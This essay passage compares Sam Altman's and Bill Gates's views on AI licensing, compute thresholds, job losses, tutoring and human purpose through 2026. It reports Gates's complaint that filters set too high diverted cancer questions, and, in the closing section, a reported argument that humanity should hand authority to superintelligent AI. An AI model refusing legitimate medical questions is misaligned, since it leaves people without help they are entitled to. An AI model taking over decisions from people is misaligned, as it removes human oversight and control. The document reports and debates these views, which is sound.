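The lower end of Altman's range, 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, is 4,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. If it grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in 2023, developers would reach 100,000 times GPT-4's compute in 2031 and a million times in 2033. No system had reached that scale when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so an agency that waited for such systems would have had none to inspect.

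Altman also spoke of a cluster above an "extremely high-power threshold", which doesn't match his first description of the threshold. Power, whether electrical or computing, measures how fast a machine can work, while training compute is a total number of operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. A developer would need roughly 580 million of them to reach 2×10^30 FLOP in 100 days. With 58 million, it could reach the same total in 1,000 days using a tenth of the power, so a limit on cluster size doesn't limit what a developer can train if it is willing to wait.

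The number five causes a further problem, because a threshold that catches today's five largest clusters could take effect immediately but would catch more clusters every year unless the agency kept raising it. A threshold at 100,000 times GPT-4 would catch none today. Altman probably had no exact figure in mind, which is reasonable in a conversation, but the choice determines whether the agency starts work now or in the 2030s. Neither threshold counts the compute a reasoning model uses to answer a question, which has become an important source of ability since o1.

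### What OpenAI asked for, and what exists

OpenAI's requests became more cautious once lawmakers began to write rules. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The governor vetoed the bill. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a heavy-handed European system of prior approval would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He could consistently oppose prior approval for ordinary products while wanting tests for five giant clusters, but his position was very different from his request two years earlier for a licensing agency.

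His tone had changed again by September 2026. Osmonbekov reported that he acknowledged the industry might need to slow the training of its most advanced models and told Fortune that capabilities, alignment, monitoring and safety "have to progress together". That month OpenAI paused training for the second time in less than three months while it investigated how to keep models within the limits set by researchers. A company that pauses voluntarily, without a treaty, can resume whenever it likes.

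By December 2026, parts of the first two stages in OpenAI's 2023 statement existed. Companies had voluntarily given outsiders access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described similar agreements between OpenAI and METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. These assessors are the closest thing to Altman's inspectors, but they need the companies' permission to work.

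American states had begun the second stage. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws rely mainly on disclosure and auditing, whereas Altman's scheme would require a model to pass international tests before release. At the federal level, an order by President Trump seeks a voluntary review of new models, according to an NPR headline listed by GeekWire.

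The international agency remains an idea. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in November, said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Gates's objection about rivalry has held up well so far, because neither government has agreed to admit an inspector. The two are talking, though, which is more than he suggested to Altman they would manage.

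### Gates's case for regulation in 2026

Gates now wants far stronger controls. In his January 2026 letter, he warned that a non-government group might use open-source AI to make a biological weapon. Fortune (2026) contrasted this warning with the letter's optimism about medicine. By 29 September, when the New York Times published his interview with Ezra Klein, he was describing the danger as present. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We crossed the cyber threshold and we crossed the bio threshold early this year."

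On cyberattacks, he pointed to models that find flaws in code people had been checking for more than 20 years. On biology, he said that small groups could now design new pathogens, which had once taken a state's resources. Outsiders can check the results behind the first claim, but the second is harder to assess because nobody can safely demonstrate it, and a group that designs a pathogen must still produce and spread it. Gates nevertheless told Klein that AI could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people, and that it "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". The introduction to The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026) remarked on how "genuinely afraid" he seemed.

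Klein asked Gates about what he said was the prevailing view in Washington, that product liability and companies' own interests would keep AI safe. Gates called reliance on self-regulation "insane". He said makers of drugs, aircraft and cars all have to meet safety rules and don't just face lawsuits afterwards. He gave another reason in an October interview with the podcast *Decoder*. According to a summary by the Chinese site Huxiu, he said investigators may never find anyone to sue after an attack with an unguarded open model.

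Gates's remedy differs from Altman's because it begins with misuse. He wants monitoring in every model, with records that let authorities see how people use it. He told NBC's *Meet the Press* that a kill switch alone would not prevent an attack, because the authorities must first know what somebody is doing. Open models could remain free to use and modify, but they would have to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still present. This would cover the smaller systems that Altman's threshold leaves out, but not copies already downloaded and running on private hardware. Monitoring also burdens honest users, as Gates acknowledged when he complained that Anthropic had set its filters too high and was diverting people with questions about cancer to weaker models.

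In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, sent on 4 December, Gates proposed seven steps for the incoming Congress's first 100 days. He wrote that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but "With AI, my feelings are different." In the fifth step, he asks for developers to share safety evaluations before release, for powers to regulate them and for reports of serious incidents. Stan (2026) lists these requests in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*. Gates also backs rules proposed by OpenAI's leaders and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His seventh step is to strengthen defences against cyber and biological attack, with an AI-based early warning system. This partly reflects the earlier hope that AI used by good people can offset AI used by bad people.

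None of the seven steps creates an international agency. Gates had said on *Decoder* that nobody had a verifiable plan for a worldwide slowdown, and that the realistic alternative was compulsory review by national governments.

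## What AI would do to work and to human purpose

The fourth of seven steps in Gates's letter to Congress is to prepare for job losses. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) quotes his warning that "many jobs will disappear, some permanently". On the podcast, Gates and Altman had both expected upheaval, but neither predicted lasting unemployment.

### Tasks, jobs and the speed of change

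Altman distinguished between tasks and jobs. He told Gates that the AI systems of 2023 "certainly can't do jobs, but they can do tasks", according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. He expected them to take on more of what people think of as a job, and people to find "new jobs and better jobs". He also thought that powerful tools let people do different things, as programmers did when they moved from punched cards to better languages. He thought later systems might write a whole program, then start and run a company, then discover new physics, but he did not say what the better jobs would be once machines could do all that.

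The speed of the change scared Altman "a little." He said people had coped with earlier upheavals because work changed over a couple of generations, and that this one would be the fastest by far.

Speed matters because workers retire gradually. Suppose careers last 40 years and the workers in an occupation are spread evenly by age, so that a quarter retire every ten years. If employers stop hiring, the occupation can shrink by a quarter in a decade without layoffs. If it has to halve in that time, another quarter of the workers must leave in mid-career. Over two generations, retirement would absorb the whole change. Even a decline without layoffs hurts young people, who can't get the jobs they would have started in.

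Gates agreed about the speed and added that this technology had "kind of no upper bound". He said it could already make support and sales calls, even if it wasn't doing original science. The lack of an upper bound could undermine Altman's comparison with the past. When tractors replaced farm workers, those workers could move to jobs that needed human thought, which no machine could then supply. If machines can also think, history is a poor guide to whether new jobs will appear. Gates did not press this point on the podcast, but he has since made it central to his argument.

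### Were programmers three times as fast?

Altman gave only one figure for productivity. He said AI could "maybe" make a programmer three times as fast, which he called "about what we see".

The best-known trial at the time found a smaller effect. Peng and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server and gave a randomly chosen group GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on an OpenAI model. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so Copilot made them about 2.3 times as fast. The task was small and involved no existing code, which suits a language model, and three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub.

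The evaluator METR tested harder conditions in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers for 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The gap between their estimates and the measured result is a good reason to distrust figures based on what users or their employers "see", including Altman's.

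In February 2026 METR reported on a second trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought both figures were probably too low, because some developers withheld from the trial the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. This problem will get worse as the tools improve, since fewer programmers will agree to work without them.

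A tool can also triple the speed of coding without tripling a programmer's output, because the programmer still has to decide what to build and check that it works. If AI triples the speed of half the work, the whole job takes two-thirds as long (1/2 + 1/6), which makes the programmer 1.5 times as fast. Altman's figure was plausible for small, new tasks in 2023 but much too high for the job as a whole.

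Models have since taken on much longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Epoch AI applied a stricter test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), grading six models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

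Altman's distinction between tasks and jobs therefore still holds at Epoch AI, though AI can now do far more of the work. A success rate of 46% saves less than 46% of the labour, because someone has to check which results are good.

### What has happened to employment

Higher productivity can raise or lower the number of jobs. Suppose programmers become three times as productive and the price of software falls to a third. If customers then buy three times as much software, the number of programmers stays the same. If they buy only twice as much, a third of the programmers lose their jobs, and if they buy four times as much, employment grows by a third. Altman could therefore be right that better tools lead to more work. Gates accepts this for software engineering, where he expects lower costs to create some new demand.

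The argument no longer holds once a machine needs no supervision, because customers can then buy any amount of software without employing another programmer. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2026), Gates sees this as the turning point because companies will then have a strong financial reason to remove the person entirely.

So far the clearest job losses are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI spread, while older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. This fits the idea that employers were using AI to avoid hiring, but interest rates also rose in those years and the technology industry retreated from its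 hiring boom. In January 2026 Fortune quoted a research note suggesting that some firms were blaming AI for layoffs caused by over-hiring. Gates told Congress in December that the effect was still relatively small.

### Office work before manual work

Altman recalled that seven to ten years earlier most people had expected automation to reach blue-collar work first, white-collar work second and creative work last or never. "Obviously, it's gone exactly the other direction," he said. This would have surprised robotics researchers less, since Hans Moravec had observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers reason like adults than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

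Altman's explanation was that invention tolerates error, so a model's hallucinations can be useful in creative work, while a robot moving heavy machinery has to be precise. This explanation fits poetry better than programming or law, where errors also do harm. Two other differences probably matter more. Developers could train language models on an enormous amount of existing text, but nobody had a comparable record of manual work. Mistakes in text are also easier to undo than physical ones, such as dropping a heavy load.

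Altman said OpenAI had started on robots too early and put the project on hold after struggling with bad simulators and tendons that broke, problems that taught it little about machine learning. It concluded that intelligence should come first and bodies later, and by 2023 it was investing a little in robotics companies. Gates worried that the excitement over ChatGPT was drawing attention away from manual work. He said that if engineers who had done well with robot legs could add arms, hands and fingers at a reasonable price, the job market for such work could change "pretty rapidly".

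Twelve days after the episode came out, Gates wrote in *Why I'm excited about these robots* that a decade earlier he would have said thinking was harder to copy than movement. He expects "smart" robots to begin competing with people on some tasks in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. If he is right, manual work would be disrupted only a few years after office work, leaving displaced office workers with fewer other jobs to move into.

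### Gates's essay of August 2026

Gates used to be relaxed about AI's effect on work and purpose. In November 2023, after the conversation with Altman was recorded but before it was released, he said that a society where people had to work only three days a week was "probably OK", according to Fortune (2023). He added that freed workers could help older people or teach smaller classes, and that "the purpose of life is not just to do jobs".

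On 26 August 2026 Gates published an essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, in which he called the AI transition one of the most turbulent times in human history. CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs* (2026) quotes his forecast that AI will take on work in law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing within a decade. He wrote that there would be some new jobs, "but without the right policies, there will be far fewer ...".

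Gates explains his reasoning in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay. He rejects the American shift from farms to offices as a precedent. The jobs most at risk, he argues, are entry- and mid-level, while most of the new jobs will require skills that take years to learn. He compares the danger with the Great Depression, when American unemployment reached about 25%. AI may not push unemployment that high, he writes, but the lost jobs will not come back when the economy recovers.

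He changed his mind mostly because of the technology. In a New York Times interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said three advances had stunned him: the graphical user interface, OpenAI's demonstration at his house in 2022, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in 2026. He knows coding best, and he found that the tool was "in a meaningful sense better than I am". He dismissed the idea that new jobs would make up for the old ones, as they had in the past.

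Gates's forecast of far fewer jobs may be too strong. Economists usually reply that people will keep some work even if machines are better at everything, because the machines are most valuable where their lead is greatest. But this argument gives less reason to think wages will hold up. Gates imagines a worker on $20 an hour losing out to a robot that costs $10 an hour. If employers can get as many of those robots as they want, they have no reason to pay a person more than $10 an hour for the same work, so the people he worries about could keep working and still be much poorer.

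His remedies start with tax. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot at once, so in his view the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". The payroll tax supports this argument better than the write-off does, since companies can deduct wages as well. But the payroll tax is small. In the United States the employer's main share is 7.65%, which raises the cost of the $20 worker to $21.53. A tax on the $10 robot would have to be about 115% to make it cost as much as the worker.

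Falling prices would weaken the effect of a tax on AI tokens. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the cost of a given level of AI performance halves in a little over three months, so a tax that doubled that cost would delay a cost-conscious employer's switch to AI by about that long. Gates claims only that such taxes would slow the change "a little" and raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. He accepts that they would reduce efficiency, and in Fortune (2026) he says the money should also go to people whose hours or wages fall and to the communities with the most losses.

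His more unusual proposal is to make some work "Human Reserved", which he likens to a nature reserve that society could develop but chooses not to. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) describes two forms. Some jobs, possibly including childcare and jury service, would be reserved for people permanently. Others would be protected temporarily because the people in them can't realistically change careers, such as a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction. Gates estimated that this could save at most 40% of employment, and only in "a very extreme form".

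Axios asked how a country could protect reserved jobs if its foreign competitors automated them. Nurseries don't face foreign competition the way factories do, so the permanent kind of protection is easier to sustain than the temporary kind meant for manufacturing workers. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, writing in GeekWire, agreed with Gates that job losses fall on the young first and that AI erodes the wages whose taxes pay for the safety net, but he thought Gates's remedies were mostly wrong.

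Altman has also become more open about the losses, but he draws a different conclusion. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected "whole classes of jobs" to disappear while the world grew rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He also wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. That is a fair point about how badly people predict future work, but the farmer's descendants had generations to find new jobs, and Altman told Gates that people wouldn't have that long this time.

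### Tutors and teachers

Education was the field where Gates had been surest that AI would add to human work. In Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates' *Episode 02* (2023), Sal Khan described Khanmigo, an AI tutor his organisation had built on GPT-4. It was meant to coach pupils without doing their work for them, and to show teachers which pupils were stuck. Khan wanted every pupil to have a tutor and every teacher to have a team of assistants, and he compared the teacher to the conductor of an orchestra. His team had found that Khanmigo judged maths answers much better if it first wrote out its working privately, a small early use of the method behind o1.

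Gates called the job market "the hardest question to answer", but he made an exception for teachers: he said there could never be too many, because in the worst case schools would have smaller classes. In the poorer countries where his foundation works, the shortage of teachers and doctors was so severe that a surplus was hardly a concern.

School budgets are limited, even if the need for teachers is infinite. A government that can buy a good AI tutor for a few dollars a pupil might hire more teachers and halve its class sizes, or it might keep the savings. Gates seems to have noticed this problem. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that his letter to Congress names teaching among the jobs that lawmakers should consider reserving for people. If demand for teachers were really infinite, their jobs would not need protecting on economic grounds.

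How much pupils learn depends heavily on how the tutor behaves. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), ran a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm, but its users' exam results were no better than those of pupils who had practised without a chatbot. The trial supports Khan's decision to withhold answers more than his hopes for what pupils would gain.

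Khan and Gates had also discussed motivation. Gates said that Khan Academy's tools had been "a miracle" for the most motivated 10% to 15% of pupils, but that reaching everyone else was difficult. Khan hoped that a tutor able to explain why a subject mattered would draw them in. By August 2026 Gates feared the opposite, writing that the same tool "could also lead to many people learning less", according to Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026). He cited a study that associated heavier AI use with less critical thinking, especially among the young, though the association doesn't show whether AI weakened their thinking or weaker thinkers used more AI.

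### Pickleball and malaria

Gates listed three worries to Altman and said that one of them, human purpose, "sort of befuddles me". He gets a lot of his excitement from being good at fighting malaria, and he imagined a machine telling him, "Bill, go play pickleball, I've got malaria eradication. You're just a slow thinker." He did not know how people would organise society after that, or what education would be for. He thought it highly uncertain that AI would get that far, but said that for the first time the chance of it happening within 20 years was "not zero".

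Altman said this was psychologically the hardest part of his work, because he got the same satisfaction from it. "In some real sense, this might be the last hard thing I ever do," he told Gates.

Gates then placed his hope in a generation that grows up without a scarcity of teachers, doctors and good ideas, and Altman agreed. Altman was confident that in a post-scarcity world, where machines supply goods and expertise so cheaply that society is no longer organised around shortage, people would never run out of problems or of ways to find fulfilment and do things for each other. Instead of solving malaria, someone might be "deciding which galaxy you like". He said people would have to go through this change because it was "an unstoppable technological course" and "the value is too great".

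Altman's reply addresses boredom better than it addresses Gates's actual worry. People still play chess although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, so people can still enjoy an activity for its own sake when machines do it better. But Gates values his work on malaria because children die if nobody does it, and once a machine does it better, his taking part could only slow it down. Choosing a galaxy would give him something to do, but nobody would need him to do it.

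The remark about doing things for each other is the better part of the reply, since some help is valuable because of who gives it. Gates uses this idea in his 2026 essay when he imagines a robot telling a patient that a disease is incurable. A robot could do this, but he thinks it shouldn't. "Human Reserved" turns Altman's hope into a policy for work of this kind. That policy can't protect Gates's own job, because more people would die if malaria eradication were reserved for slower human thinkers.

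Neither man discussed income in this part of the conversation, though Gates's essay describes employment as the way most people pay for the basics, as well as a source of dignity and social connection. As billionaires, Gates and Altman could treat a life without work as a purely philosophical problem, but most people would first have to work out how to pay the rent.

In the podcast's next and last episode, Gates and the data scientist Hannah Ritchie discussed what they would ask a time traveller from 2100. According to Royle (2024), in *If Bill Gates could ask a time traveler anything*, Gates would ask where the world got its energy and how AI was helping people come together, or "how they dealt with that challenge". The article's headline presents the AI question as one about whether AI doomed humanity, which is darker than Gates's quoted words. Ritchie would ask what share of people lived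 on less than $20 a day, and Gates agreed that the test was quality of life. By that test, his own loss of purpose would matter very little compared with the benefit of a machine that ended malaria.

### Who stays in charge

Altman's word "unstoppable" is in tension with his more recent statements. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argued that once an AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, as self-driving cars might be, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Altman had taken the opposite position earlier that month, saying "I want people to have the agency over the future" and, at a New York Times conference, calling a gradual handover a "terrible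 idea".

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they built. Axios stood by its report.

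Amodei's distinction is useful, but it leaves open how much people would still decide. Altman described to Gates an AI that someone could tell to "go start and run this company for me". That AI would be completing a task, but it would also be making thousands of decisions about other people's work. If AIs ran most companies this way, voters could keep all their formal powers and still have little say over the economy.

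The machine in Gates's example doesn't govern anyone either. It takes over malaria eradication because it is better at the work, and a free electorate might gladly vote to let it. Even if Altman got everything he asked for in November and people stayed firmly in charge, Gates would still be left playing pickleball instead of working to eradicate malaria.
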